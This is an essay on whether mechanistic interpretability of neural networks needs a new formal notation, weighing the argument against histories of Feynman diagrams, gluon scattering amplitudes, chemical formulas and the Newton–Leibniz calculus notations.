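# Does understanding neural network internals require new formal notation?

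## What does it mean to say that a field lacks a notation?

An artificial neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations whose results depend on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. The operations come in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's results as its input. The networks behind chatbots have billions or even trillions of weights, which start at random values. A separate algorithm then repeatedly adjusts them to make the network slightly better at predicting the next word of a text. Anyone with a copy of the finished network can read every weight, record every number the network computes between a prompt and an answer, and write out each operation in ordinary university mathematics. Yet nobody can explain how the network does most of what it does. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* compares the available data to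 a perfect map of a brain with an electrode on every neuron, and adds that the numbers "don't add up to an explanation". Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that people who look inside these systems find "vast matrices of billions of numbers".

Interpretability is the study of what a trained network computes internally and how. Mechanistic interpretability is the part that tries to recover the steps of the computation. Some researchers suspect that their work is hard partly because they lack a notation like the one Feynman diagrams gave physicists. A notation here means a system of marks with rules for forming expressions, a fixed meaning for each expression, and usually rules for transforming one expression into another.

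Results from late 2026 partly correct the claim that nobody can read the weights. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, gave OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra the 17,253 weights of a small network as plain numbers, and Astra correctly named the video game that the network had learned to play. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, got the same result, but found that the answer came mostly from the first layer, whose weights reflect the game's layout, meaning which objects appear in which places. A person can also see this layout by plotting those weights as a heatmap. The team also designed three new games. Astra could again tell how these were laid out, but it usually failed to work out their rules, for example the effect of each action. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about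 Neural Network's Weights*, found a similar limit when testing Claude Opus 5.5 on small image classifiers, mostly in single runs. The model's arithmetic near the input and the output was accurate, but it took the meanings from familiar public datasets, and so described a classifier of satellite photographs as a classifier of animals. *Weight Oracles* (2026), which trained a language model to simulate tiny transformers from their weights, found that the bottleneck was chaining many operations together, not access to the weights.

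More instructive evidence comes from networks that nobody trained.

Astra can also write a game-playing network weight by weight. Goworek and colleagues asked two models to translate one such network into Python code without running it, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. The network uses only 815 of its 20,486 weights, whereas a conventionally trained network of the same design uses nearly all of them. *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani, 2026) reports the same divide between written and trained networks on a larger benchmark, where 241 of Astra's 243 failures involved trained ones. Both kinds of network consist of the same kind of numbers and obey the same formulas, so the opacity of trained networks comes from the way training arranges those numbers. People may lack a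 good way of writing that arrangement down, or it may have no short description.

### What is inside a transformer

Most of the networks in question are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of *d* numbers. The numbers that a network computes between input and output are its activations. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, need only a few lines for the rest. Each token position has one running vector, the residual stream, and layer *k* adds two results to it:

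hₖ = hₖ₋₁ + Attnₖ(hₖ₋₁) + MLPₖ(h′ₖ)

Here h′ₖ is the stream after the first addition, and the formula omits a rescaling step. Since layers only add to the stream, its value at any depth is the initial vector plus the sum of all contributions so far, so researchers can ask what each component contributed.

Attn stands for a set of attention heads that work in parallel and move information between positions. Each head computes query, key and value vectors for every position. It compares the query at one position with the keys at the positions it can draw on, converts the scores into proportions that sum to one, and mixes the values in those proportions. It then multiplies the mixture by a matrix to produce its contribution to the stream. MLP stands for multi-layer perceptron, a block that computes W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂ separately at each position. The block multiplies h by a matrix and adds a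 constant vector, applies a simple function σ to every entry (for instance, replacing negative numbers with zero), then multiplies and adds again. The entries of the intermediate vector are the block's neurons.

The formulas don't specify what the activations represent. Researchers use the word feature for a property of the input that a network represents, though they have no agreed definition. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so features don't match neurons one to one. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because the network represents many more features than it has dimensions. The directions that represent the features then cannot all be at right angles to one another, but they can be close to it, and each neuron helps represent many features. Barez and colleagues consider the hypothesis unproven for large language models, since neurons with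 several meanings can also arise in networks that have enough neurons to give each feature its own.

The linear representation hypothesis says that a feature corresponds to a direction φ in the space of activations. Adding a multiple of φ to the activations should then change the network's behaviour in the matching way, and the projection of h onto φ should measure how strongly the feature is present. In its strong form the hypothesis covers all concepts, so that every activation vector is approximately a weighted sum of feature directions:

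h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

The weak form covers only some concepts. Barez and colleagues find good support for it and substantial evidence against the strong form, including features spread over several interacting subspaces.

Sparse autoencoders assume this picture. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions D and approximates each activation vector h as Dz, where z is a list of coefficients that are mostly zero. It is trained to minimise the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of z. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in a medium-sized model this way, and that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. A transcoder also uses a few features at a time, but it predicts the output of an MLP block from the block's input, so it describes a step of the computation rather than a state.

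### Words, notation, formalism, theory

The complaint that interpretability lacks a language can refer to four different shortages, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

A field may lack words for some of the things it studies. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, a 2018 article on image-recognition networks, gives the example of the column of shimmering light where the sun hits rippling water, which everybody recognises but English has no good name for. Networks may also use concepts that match no human category, and one proposal is to coin new words for them. A new word doesn't need rules for manipulating it, as long as people use it for the same thing.

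A field can have words for what it studies and still lack a notation. In *Mathematical Notations* (2025), Schlimm defines a notational system as a set of systematically constructed expressions, each an arrangement of characters, and calls the system operative when it has rules for turning expressions into other expressions. The diagrams in machine-learning papers do not meet that standard. *Structuralist analysis for neural network system diagrams* (2021) surveyed diagrams from leading language-processing conferences and found little consistency in them, whereas electronic engineers share standard, complete diagrams. The researchers who drew the networks knew what they had built but had no shared notation for it.

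A formalism is a notation together with the definitions and theorems that establish what can be inferred with it. Schlimm recounts that Georg Cantor introduced a notation for sets before anyone had settled which collections count as sets. Cantor reportedly said that he pictured a set as an abyss. His notation still lacked the definitions needed to justify inferences with it.

A field may have notation, definitions and theorems and still lack a true theory. The strong linear representation hypothesis can be written in one line of linear algebra, whose definitions and theorems are well established. If the hypothesis is false of a given network, changing the notation will not make it true.

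These shortages are easy to confuse in retrospect. Schlimm's example is the use of algebra in geometry, which Vieta and Descartes began. Schlimm sees this mainly as a new mapping between two subjects that already had notations, though later writers sometimes present it as a revolution in notation. Schlimm also holds that a notation can open or close off lines of research, and is just as critical of the opposite mistake, the view that notations only label content people already have.

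### The argument from history

The case for a new notation also applies to alignment theory, a neighbouring field that studies what it would take for an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend, and how anyone could verify that it does. Alignment theory works largely with general mathematical models of agents and goals, often without referring to any particular network.

Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

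1. Some earlier sciences had the relevant facts or equations and made little headway with them until someone introduced a new notation.
2. The notation caused a good part of the progress that followed.
3. Interpretability, and perhaps alignment theory, is in the same position now: the numbers and the equations are available, and people lack a way of writing down what they amount to.
4. What networks compute has enough regular structure for some notation to express it briefly and correctly.
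5. Therefore a new notation would advance the understanding of networks.

A similar argument appears in *on developing a mathematical theory of interpretability*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment research. The essay argues that interpretability may need a much more developed mathematical framework before anyone can rely on it for safety. The more substantive of its two analogies is algebraic topology, where mathematicians worked long and hard to turn simple intuitions about shapes into a rigorous theory, with tools that apply to shapes nobody has studied before. The other is the theory of Lie groups (the mathematics of continuous symmetries), which became so useful to physicists partly because a large community of pure mathematicians had already developed it. Both analogies support the need for a formalism, which a notation alone would not provide. The essay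 also raises the doubt, relevant to premise 4, that nature may suit mathematical description in a way that a network trained on data does not.

*What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2026) goes further and rejects premise 4. Training supplies examples rather than rules and favours whatever route is statistically efficient, so on this view it is a confusion to search for the rules behind a particular answer. That seems too strong as a general claim. Quanta Magazine describes progress in identifying procedures that language models use to do simple arithmetic or retrieve relevant words from earlier in a sentence, though nobody programmed those procedures. But the same article mentions models that follow different procedures for variants of one task, for no apparent reason, and models with many independent groups of components that do exactly the same thing. A notation could describe all of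 this correctly but still be long.

The conclusion also has three versions, which differ in strength. The weakest is that new notation would help. *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (2024) makes roughly this claim when it recommends its diagrams as a "useful tool" for understanding and communicating results. A few derivations that become shorter or clearer in the new notation would be enough to establish this version.

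A bolder version holds that new notation would greatly speed progress. Supporting it would require evidence that people using the notation reached results that others, without it, missed or reached much later. Abbott (2024) comes close to this version in *Neural Circuit Diagrams*, writing that linear algebra plus improvised diagrams "fails to offer the necessary precision to understand architectures in all their detail". But engineers fix an architecture before training, so a perfect diagram of it would be the same for a trained network and for one with random weights.

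The strongest version of the claim is that understanding requires new notation. This assumes that existing mathematics, better experiments and automated tools are not enough without it, so a single clear success using only those would refute the claim for that task. Whether new notation is required also depends on what the understanding is for. Barez and colleagues describe a split between researchers who want a complete causal account of a model's computation and researchers who want safety interventions that work without one. The first group might need a notation that the second could do without.

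Premise 1 depends on what new notations did in earlier sciences, and premise 2 on whether they caused the progress or arrived along with it. How much would follow from the two together depends on how a notation helps and what it cannot help with. Premise 3 fails for interpretability if researchers mainly lack words for what they find, or lack true theories. For alignment theory, it must be checked separately against the state of work on agents and goals. Premise 4 can be tested against the existing candidates, which are tensor diagrams, programming languages for transformers, circuit diagrams, causal abstraction and category theory. The extra premise behind "required" depends on how far the work can go without any new notation.

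## What did new notations do in earlier sciences?

Leibniz's notation for calculus may be the most famous notation that people credit with advancing a science. Feynman diagrams are a better test of the historical argument, because physicists already had the equations but could not get answers out of them. Historians have also recorded in detail who used the diagrams and for what.

### Feynman diagrams

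Quantum electrodynamics (QED) is the quantum theory of electric and magnetic forces. Two electrons repel each other by exchanging virtual photons, particles of light that exist only for the duration of the exchange. The electrons can exchange any number of photons, so a physicist calculating the probability of a given collision has to add up a contribution from every possibility. Each extra photon multiplies the contribution by e², where e is the electron's charge, and in suitable units e² is about 1/137. The contributions therefore shrink quickly, and the physicist can stop after the first few, a method called perturbation theory.

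Theorists knew all this by the 1930s but still could not carry out the calculations. Kaiser, in *Physics and Feynman's Diagrams* (2005), describes a student of Werner Heisenberg's who attempted only the first round of corrections in the mid-1930s. That calculation had hundreds of distinct terms. Single contributions ran to four or five lines of algebra, and it was easy to confuse two terms or leave one out. The second problem was that a virtual photon can carry any amount of energy, and answers beyond the simplest approximation kept coming out infinite.

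Richard Feynman devised his diagrams to keep track of the terms. A straight line stands for an electron and a wavy line for a photon. A vertex, where two electron lines meet one photon line, stands for the emission or absorption of a photon. Kaiser gives a simplified version of the rules for turning drawings into a formula:

1. Draw every topologically distinct way in which the process can happen.
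2. Write B(x, y) for each virtual electron line from x to y, C(x, y) for each virtual photon line, and eD for each vertex.
3. Integrate over all the points that involve virtual particles.
4. Add up the results. The squared magnitude of the total is the probability.

Suppose an electron scatters off an electromagnetic field. The simplest diagram has one vertex and contributes eD. In the next simplest, the electron emits a photon at point 1, meets the field at point 0 and reabsorbs the photon at point 2:

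e³ ∫ D B(1,0) D B(0,2) D C(1,2)

The three vertices supply three factors of e and three of D, the two stretches of electron line supply the Bs, and the photon supplies the C. At the level after that there are seven diagrams with five vertices each. In one of them the photon turns into a loop of electron line between points 3 and 4 before the electron reabsorbs it:

e⁵ ∫ D B(1,0) D B(0,2) D C(1,3) D B(3,4) D B(4,3) C(4,2)

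Drawing all seven diagrams gives a complete list of the terms at that level, and the number of vertices roughly indicates how much each term matters. But physicists still have to work out the integrals, most of which are infinite. Feynman used the diagrams to write the integrals down, then altered them one at a time to remove the infinities. For this step, called renormalisation, he used some tricks of his own and some he borrowed.

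Feynman first presented his diagrams in the spring of 1948, to 28 theorists at a private meeting in Pennsylvania. Julian Schwinger had just spent most of the day explaining how to remove the same infinities without diagrams. Niels Bohr, Paul Dirac and Edward Teller kept interrupting Feynman to ask how his drawings fitted the principles of quantum physics, and others asked what rules governed them. According to the American Physical Society, Bohr and Dirac concluded that he did not understand quantum mechanics, although he could solve complex problems far faster than people who used Schwinger's method. The confusion lasted into the winter of 1950, when a graduate student and two postdocs were writing each other long letters to find out why they got different answers from what was supposed to be the same calculation.

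Freeman Dyson, a younger colleague who had talked at length with both Feynman and Schwinger, supplied much of what the audience had asked for. In two papers that came out months before Feynman's own, he proved that Feynman's method, Schwinger's and a third by Tomonaga Sin-itiro are mathematically equivalent. He also derived the diagrams from the first principles of the theory and gave step-by-step rules for drawing and translating them, which turned Feynman's notation into a formalism. Dyson then used the topology of the diagrams, meaning which lines join which vertices, to prove that physicists can remove the infinities from any QED calculation, however complicated. Feynman, Schwinger and Tomonaga had managed this only for the first round of corrections in a few specific problems. A faster way of writing out terms would not have been enough for Dyson's proof, because it covers infinitely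 many diagrams.

The best-known early calculation came from the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where Dyson was teaching the diagrams to his fellow postdocs. Two of them, Robert Karplus and Norman Kroll, calculated the electron's magnetic moment up to the level with seven diagrams. They got 1.001147, in units where the uncorrected theory gives 1, which agreed very well with the latest measurements. Eight years later other physicists found a series of algebraic errors in the calculation, which the diagrams did not prevent. The errors affected the fifth decimal place. *Grassmannian Geometry of Scattering Amplitudes* (Trnka, 2018), a set of lecture slides, lists the theoretical value of 1957 as 2.0023193 on a scale twice as large, or about 1.001160 in Karplus and Kroll's units. Physicists later used the same bookkeeping for much larger calculations, and since the 1980s Tom Kinoshita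 of Cornell has extended this one to a level with 891 distinct diagrams.

In *Tools without Theories*, a review of Kaiser's book on Feynman diagrams, Smeenk asks whether the diagrams contributed anything beyond the mathematics underneath them. Dyson thought they added nothing to the mathematics and were just an easy way to generate the terms. Feynman disagreed, and many later physicists have argued that the diagrams come first. Smeenk finds the diagrams' own contribution hard to isolate and suggests asking instead whether different people reliably reach the same conclusions with them. In 1950 people evidently did not always do so, even though Dyson's rules were in print.

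The diagrams spread more through teaching than through print. Kaiser studied the articles that used them between 1949 and 1954 in the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal. The Princeton postdocs and the students and colleagues they trained in their next jobs submitted more than four-fifths of these articles. Of the 114 authors, the great majority had learned the method from Dyson or one of his pupils, and all but two of the others had dealt with Feynman directly. More than 80 percent were still students or postdocs when they started using the diagrams, and most older physicists never did. One of Dyson's first converts advised a student at the University of Pennsylvania to change topic or leave graduate school, because nobody from the Princeton network was there to teach the method. Soviet physicists, cut off by the Cold War, took up the diagrams in earnest only after face-to-face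 workshops with Americans resumed in the mid-1950s.

These figures are good evidence of how a notation spreads but weak evidence of how useful it is, because a well-placed group of teachers could also have spread a mediocre one. Having few users outside its inventors' circle after five years doesn't count heavily against a newer notation, since Feynman diagrams were in much the same position.

The figures on use are more surprising. Fewer than 20 percent of those articles used the diagrams for the long QED calculations that Feynman had built them for. More than half applied them to nuclear physics, where particle accelerators were turning up dozens of new particles, and where the method had no right to work. Experiments put the strength of the nuclear coupling, g², somewhere between 7 and 57, in the units that make e² about 1/137. In QED the factors for successive exchanges shrink from 1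 to 1/137 to about 1/19,000. With a coupling of 7 they grow from 1 to 7 to 49, and with 57 they grow from 1 to 57 to 3,249. The most complicated diagrams then swamp the simple ones, so stopping after a few terms gives an answer that means nothing. Feynman himself warned Enrico Fermi in 1951: "Don't believe any calculation in meson theory which uses a Feynman diagram!" (Mesons were among the new particles.)

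Physicists kept drawing the diagrams anyway and found other uses for them. Some treated them as pictures of collisions and used them to keep track of which particles took part in which reactions, a practice Kaiser likens to botanical classification. Others counted vertices to guess which of two effects would be stronger, even when they could calculate neither. A group around Geoffrey Chew in Berkeley tried to make the diagrams the basis of a new theory to replace the one Dyson had derived them from. Physicists had no reliable scheme for calculating nuclear forces until 1973, when David Gross, David Politzer and Frank Wilczek discovered that the strong force becomes weak at high energies. Before then, theorists had no small number to expand in, and the diagrams could not supply one.

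### Gluon scattering

The theory that those three worked on, quantum chromodynamics (QCD), describes quarks and the gluons that carry the strong force between them. Gluons differ from photons in that they also interact with one another, three or four at a vertex. In a high-energy collision two gluons can turn into several, and experimenters need to know how often this happens before they can recognise anything new among the debris. At these energies the coupling is small enough for perturbation theory, so the diagrams work in principle. The difficulty is how many there are. Mangano and Parke (1990), in *Multi-Parton Amplitudes in Gauge Theories*, give the counts for the lowest-order contributions, where the diagrams have no closed loops:

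| Gluons, counting the two incoming ones | Diagrams |
|---|---|
| 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 25 |
| 6 | 220 |
| 7 | 2,485 |
| 8 | 34,300 |
| 9 | 559,405 |
| 10 | 10,525,900 |

The entry for six gluons needs checking, because Stephen Parke and Tomasz Taylor, who first calculated the process in 1985, wrote that they had computed 240 diagrams. Counting by hand gives 220 ways to connect six labelled gluons, of which 105 use only three-gluon vertices, 105 use one four-gluon vertex and 10 use two. The 240 were different diagrams. The 1985 article, which Bourjaily reproduces in *Revolutions in Our Understanding of the Laws of Nature*, shows that Parke and Taylor used supersymmetry, a mathematical relation between particles of different spin, to obtain the gluon result from easier processes in which particles of spin zero or one-half replace most or all of the gluons. The article lists 33, 11 and 16 diagrams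 for these processes, 60 in all, and uses them for four arrangements of the momenta, which would account for the 240.

Their answer filled about eight pages with matrices and algebraic expressions. A computer could evaluate it at ten collision configurations in under a second, so experimenters had what they needed. Parke and Taylor closed by hoping for a simple form that would make it "a theorist's delight" as well. About six months later they guessed one, and the guess extended in an obvious way to any number of gluons. Dixon (2013), in *A brief introduction to modern amplitude methods*, writes it like this:

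A(1⁺, …, j⁻, …, l⁻, …, n⁺) = i ⟨j l⟩⁴ / (⟨1 2⟩ ⟨2 3⟩ ⋯ ⟨n 1⟩)

A is an amplitude, a complex number whose squared magnitude gives a probability. It covers one cyclic ordering of the gluons' colours (their charges under the strong force), and the full amplitude is a sum over the orderings. The numbers 1 to n label the gluons. Physicists treat all of them as outgoing by reversing the momentum and helicity of the two incoming ones. The superscripts give the helicity, which is plus when a gluon's spin points along its motion and minus when it points against it. Gluons j and l have minus helicity, and all the others have plus. The i in front is the square root of −1.

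The angle brackets are spinor products. A massless particle with energy E and momentum (p₁, p₂, p₃) satisfies E² = p₁² + p₂² + p₃². Put these four numbers into a two-by-two matrix with rows (E + p₃, p₁ − ip₂) and (p₁ + ip₂, E − p₃). Its determinant is E² − p₁² − p₂² − p₃², which is zero, and a non-zero matrix of this size with zero determinant is always a column of two numbers times a row of two numbers. Call the column λ and the row λ̃. If gluon 1 has the column (u₁, v₁) and gluon 2 has (u₂, v₂), then, up to a conventional sign,

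⟨1 2⟩ = u₁v₂ − v₁u₂

The product is zero when the two gluons move in the same direction, and it changes sign when they swap places. The rows give a second product, [1 2], in the same way. Multiplying the two kinds of product gives ⟨1 2⟩[2 1] = s₁₂, the square of the pair's combined energy and momentum, which physicists had always used. So a spinor product is the square root of s₁₂ times a complex phase. When gluons 1 and 2 are the minus ones in a four-gluon collision, the squared magnitude of the whole formula is (s₁₂/s₂₃)².

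The formula is far shorter than eight pages, but it does not cover every case. Of the 64 possible helicity combinations for six gluons, 14 have zero amplitude. The formula and its mirror image, with plus and minus exchanged, cover another 30. The remaining 20 have three gluons of each helicity and need longer expressions. There are also 120 colour orderings to sum over.

How much of this is due to notation? Surprisingly little, if notation means the brackets. Someone who replaced every ⟨a b⟩ by its definition would get a longer formula that still fitted in a few lines. Someone who squared it would not need spinor products at all, because each bracket would turn into an ordinary s:

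|A|² = sⱼₗ⁴ / (s₁₂ s₂₃ ⋯ sₙ₁)

Parke and Taylor first published their result as a squared amplitude. The abstract of their 1986 letter, reprinted in Parke's *Amplitudes in Gauge Theories* (2018), describes it that way and says it holds to leading order in the number of colours. Trnka credits the spinor form to a paper from the following year, so the result's simplicity could already be seen in the older notation.

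The larger gains came from deciding what to calculate. *Lovely as a Tree Amplitude* (Physics Today, 2004) explains that the textbook rules describe each gluon's helicity with a four-component vector, which has more components than the physics needs. The surplus cancels in the final answer but makes every earlier step longer. If the physicist fixes the helicities at the start and chooses the vectors cleverly, many terms are zero immediately. In *Duality and Multi-Gluon Scattering*, Mangano, Parke and Xu (1987) added the separation by colour ordering, an idea they took from string theory, and obtained simple expressions for the whole six-gluon amplitude. Mangano and Parke also credit supersymmetry and formulas that build an amplitude from smaller ones. All of these are mathematical or physical ideas that could be written in several notations.

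Dixon gives a physical reason why spinor products suit gluons so well. When two gluons become parallel, the amplitude grows like 1/√s, and its phase turns as the pair rotates about its direction of travel. Both effects follow from the conservation of angular momentum, and the inverse spinor product 1/⟨a b⟩ has exactly this size and phase. For particles without spin, the amplitude grows like 1/s, without this phase, so spinor products would not help.

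The right choice of variables almost completely determines the formula. Multiplying a gluon's λ by a number t and dividing its λ̃ by t leaves its momentum unchanged, but the amplitude must change by a factor of t² if the gluon has minus helicity and 1/t² if it has plus. Trnka argues that this fixes the form if only angle brackets appear. The reasoning is short if we add that this amplitude blows up only when neighbours in the colour ordering become parallel. That condition puts the brackets of neighbours in the denominator, where they contribute the 1/t² required for each plus gluon. The minus gluons, j and l, get the same 1/t², so each requires another factor of t⁴, which only ⟨j l⟩⁴ provides. A physicist working with momenta alone could not make this argument.

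The new variables could also express things that the old ones could not. For three massless gluons every s is zero, so their amplitude can't be written in terms of s. But if the momenta are allowed complex values, ⟨1 2⟩ can be non-zero while s₁₂ = ⟨1 2⟩[2 1] is zero, and three-gluon amplitudes make sense. In 2004 Ruth Britto, Freddy Cachazo and Bo Feng proposed a way to build larger amplitudes out of these. Their method replaces λ₁ by λ₁ + zλₙ and λ̃ₙ by λ̃ₙ − zλ̃₁, where z is a complex number. Both gluons stay massless and the total momentum stays the same. The amplitude is now a function of z, and a standard theorem of complex analysis recovers its value at z = 0 from the points where it splits into two smaller amplitudes. For the Parke–Taylor formula only one such split contributes, a three-gluon amplitude joined to the same formula for n − 1 gluons, so Dixon proves the formula by induction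 in about two pages. Fritz Berends and Walter Giele had already proved it by another method, two years after Parke and Taylor guessed it.

Dixon's notes compare two formulas for a six-gluon amplitude with three gluons of each helicity. In the 1980s physicists wrote it as a sum of three terms. The newer method gives two terms, which show more clearly what happens when gluons become parallel. Both formulas use spinor products, so the improvement came from the method, not the notation.

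The gluon case is the more encouraging of the two for anyone hoping for a better description of neural networks. A calculation with 220 diagrams had a one-line answer for many of its cases, and that answer was not apparent from the diagrams. But Parke and Taylor already had a complete long answer to check a short one against. Interpretability researchers can similarly run a network and check any proposed description against its behaviour, but they lack an equivalent of the symmetries that made the short formula almost inevitable.

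### Chemical formulas and paper tools

Early in the nineteenth century, the Swedish chemist Jacob Berzelius began to write substances as formulas, with one or two letters for each element and a number for its proportion. Chemists still use the system, though Berzelius put the numbers above the line. Crease (2019), in *Paper tools*, notes that people now assume the formulas show chemicals "as they really are". The historian Ursula Klein has argued that the formulas changed what chemists did. She calls them a paper tool, which a scientist uses on paper much as an experimenter uses instruments. Klein (2003), in *Experiments, Models, Paper Tools*, presents the formulas as a means of creating order in organic chemistry, which was then in chaos, rather than merely a convenient shorthand.

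A modern example makes it clear how one can work with a formula. Alcohol and acetic acid react to give ethyl acetate, a common solvent:

C₂H₆O + C₂H₄O₂ → C₄H₈O₂ + H₂O

A chemist who had identified only the solvent could subtract its formula from the total on the left. The remaining two hydrogens and one oxygen would suggest looking for water. The subtraction takes seconds and produces a claim that an experiment can check. Klein's article *Paper Tools in Experimental Cultures* (2001) examines similar uses of formulas before the middle of the century. Chemists used formulas to classify organic substances in new ways and to investigate reactions, and the formulas had a part in the rise of synthetic carbon chemistry. All of this relied on elements combining in definite proportions, which gave the numbers in the formulas a fixed meaning.

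Kaiser applied Klein's idea to Feynman diagrams, and Crease concludes from Kaiser's work that a theoretical tool can outlive the theory it was made for. Nuclear physicists in the 1950s, for example, kept using the diagrams where the original method of calculation had failed. Chemical formulas worked better in their new uses, at least by Klein's account, and one likely reason is that chemists could test in the laboratory what they had worked out on paper. Gordin, in *Paper tools and periodic tables*, reports something similar about early versions of the periodic table, from John Newlands's "Law of Octaves" to Dmitrii Mendeleev's drafts of 1869. Whether chemists accepted an arrangement depended heavily on how its author balanced empirical data against theoretical manipulation.

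## Was the notation the cause of the progress?

Calculus provides rules for finding how fast one quantity changes as another does, and for working back from a rate of change to a total. Isaac Newton developed it in the mid-1660s, and Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz developed it independently about ten years later, in a different notation. British mathematicians kept Newton's notation for over a century, while most Continental mathematicians used Leibniz's. Few episodes in history come closer to an experiment on notation, because the two communities started with roughly the same mathematics but wrote it differently.

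Newton and Leibniz disagreed about how much notation mattered. In 1712 a committee of the Royal Society, which Newton secretly guided, reported that their methods were the same "excepting the Name and Mode of Notation". Guicciardini (2017), in *The Newton–Leibniz Calculus Controversy, 1708–1730*, explains that Newton played down notation and was proudest of his methods for finding areas with infinite series. Leibniz considered an efficient notation and the rules for using it to be the discovery itself.

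### One derivation in two notations

Suppose y = u³ and u = x² + 1. The chain rule gives the rate at which y changes with x by combining the rates for the two steps.

Newton thinks of x, u and y as flowing in time and writes ẋ for the speed of x, which he calls its fluxion. In a very short time o, x grows by ẋo and u grows by u̇o, so

u + u̇o = (x + ẋo)² + 1 = x² + 2xẋo + ẋ²o² + 1

Subtracting u = x² + 1 and dividing by o leaves u̇ = 2xẋ + ẋ²o. The last term vanishes as o shrinks to nothing, so u̇ = 2xẋ. The same steps give ẏ = 3u²u̇, and substitution gives

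ẏ = 3u² · 2xẋ = 6x(x² + 1)²ẋ

Leibniz leaves time out and writes dx for an infinitely small difference in x. The difference in u is then 2x dx + (dx)². He drops (dx)² because it is negligible beside dx, which leaves du = 2x dx. Likewise dy = 3u² du, and so

dy = 3u² · 2x dx = 6x(x² + 1)² dx

In general form the rule looks like this:

| Newton | Leibniz |
|---|---|
| ẏ/ẋ = (ẏ/u̇)(u̇/ẋ) | dy/dx = (dy/du)(du/dx) |

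The chain rule looks like cancelling fractions in Newton's dot notation as much as in Leibniz's, although teachers often praise Leibniz's notation for this. The cancellation was also easier to justify in Newton's notation, because fluxions are ordinary finite speeds and u̇ cancels whenever it isn't zero, whereas nobody at the time could say exactly what an infinitely small du was.

Newton's followers did use fluxions as ratios. In one of their formulas, the force holding a body in orbit is proportional to ṗ/(p³ṙ), where r is the body's distance from the centre of force and p is the distance from that centre to the tangent of the orbit. Changing each dot to a d gives dp/(p³dr), and Guicciardini notes that Pierre Varignon had published an equivalent result in France in 1701. A book review from the Mathematical Association of America endorses Guicciardini's finding that until about 1740 British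 and Continental mathematicians could easily read each other's work and translate dots into d's.

The notations differ more in harder problems. A dot sits on one letter, but a d can go in front of a whole expression, and dⁿ can stand for taking differences n times. Applied to a product, this gives

d²(uv) = u d²v + 2 du dv + v d²u

d³(uv) = u d³v + 3 du d²v + 3 d²u dv + v d³u

The coefficients are those of (a + b)² and (a + b)³, and with dⁿ one can write the rule for every n at once. Dots also fail to show which variable is changing. The height y of a vibrating string depends on both the position x along the string and the time t, and its motion obeys, in modern notation,

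∂²y/∂t² = c² ∂²y/∂x²

where c is the speed of waves on the string. The left side is just ÿ. The right side has no equivalent in dots unless someone adds a new mark. Where everything depends on time alone the dots are shorter, and physicists still use them there.

An early success of Leibniz's method was the shape of a hanging chain, which mathematicians had been trying to find since Galileo. If s is the length of chain measured from the lowest point, the balance of forces gives c dy = s dx, where c is now a constant of the chain. Write p for the slope dy/dx. Then cp = s, and so c dp = ds. A tiny piece of chain is the long side of a right-angled triangle with sides dx and dy, so ds = √(1 + p²) dx, and

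dp/√(1 + p²) = dx/c

Each side now contains only one variable, and integrating twice gives y = c cosh(x/c), apart from constants that fix the position. Johann Bernoulli of Basel solved the problem by similar means in 1691. When David Gregory, a Scottish follower of Newton, published a faulty solution in 1697, Leibniz blamed Newton's method. But Gregory had reached the correct differential equation by wrong reasoning, so his notation probably did not cause the error. Integration was still not routine in Leibniz's notation. Guicciardini calls it a craft, and several mathematicians travelled to Basel to learn it from Bernoulli.

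### The "dot-age"

According to the usual story, British mathematicians stayed loyal to Newton after his quarrel with Leibniz, kept using his clumsy dot notation and geometrical proofs, and fell far behind mathematicians on the Continent. Charles Babbage, who later designed mechanical computers, called the period the "dot-age", a pun on "dotage".

The dates don't fit this story very well. Guicciardini (2007) argues in *La época del punto* that mathematics in Newton's tradition flourished in the first half of the eighteenth century, when the British were already using the dots. In *The Reception of Newton's Method of Series and Fluxions in Eighteenth-Century Europe*, he lists results from this tradition that became part of Continental mathematicians' education, including Taylor's expansion and De Moivre's theorem. The second book of Colin Maclaurin's *Treatise of Fluxions* (1742) is symbolic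 and opens with a defence of symbols, despite the treatise's reputation for old-fashioned geometry. Since the notation was the same in the good decades and the bad ones, it cannot explain the decline by itself.

Mathematics on the Continent changed around 1750. Leonhard Euler and others turned calculus from a way to study curves into a study of functions, which they understood as formulas built from variables and constants. They went on to functions of several variables, to equations like the one for the vibrating string, and to the calculus of variations, which looks for the curve or function that makes some quantity as large or small as possible. British authors rarely cited this work until the early nineteenth century.

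In 1808, the Scottish mathematician John Playfair wrote that someone who had mastered everything on mathematics written in Britain might still get stuck on the first page of Euler or d'Alembert. He considered the difference in notation as a possible reason but thought it was easily overcome. He instead blamed ignorance of the principles and methods that Euler and d'Alembert took for granted. *Mathematical analysis and physical astronomy in Great Britain and Ireland, 1790-1831* (Craik, 2016) quotes this passage but leaves out the remark about notation.

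Historians have proposed several other causes. The academies in Paris, Berlin and St Petersburg paid mathematicians to do research, while the Royal Society did not pay its fellows. Joseph Banks, a naturalist and the Society's president for more than forty years, kept several mathematicians out and forced another, Charles Hutton, from office as foreign secretary. Cambridge taught mathematics mainly to train the minds of future clergymen and lawyers, and favoured geometry for this. Leibniz had also urged his followers to calculate with symbols without first settling what they referred to, whereas British mathematicians wanted each step to make sense in terms of motion. Guicciardini concludes only that British conditions did not favour Euler's kind of calculus. He doesn't claim that they caused the split, because people outside the main institutions can still do excellent work.

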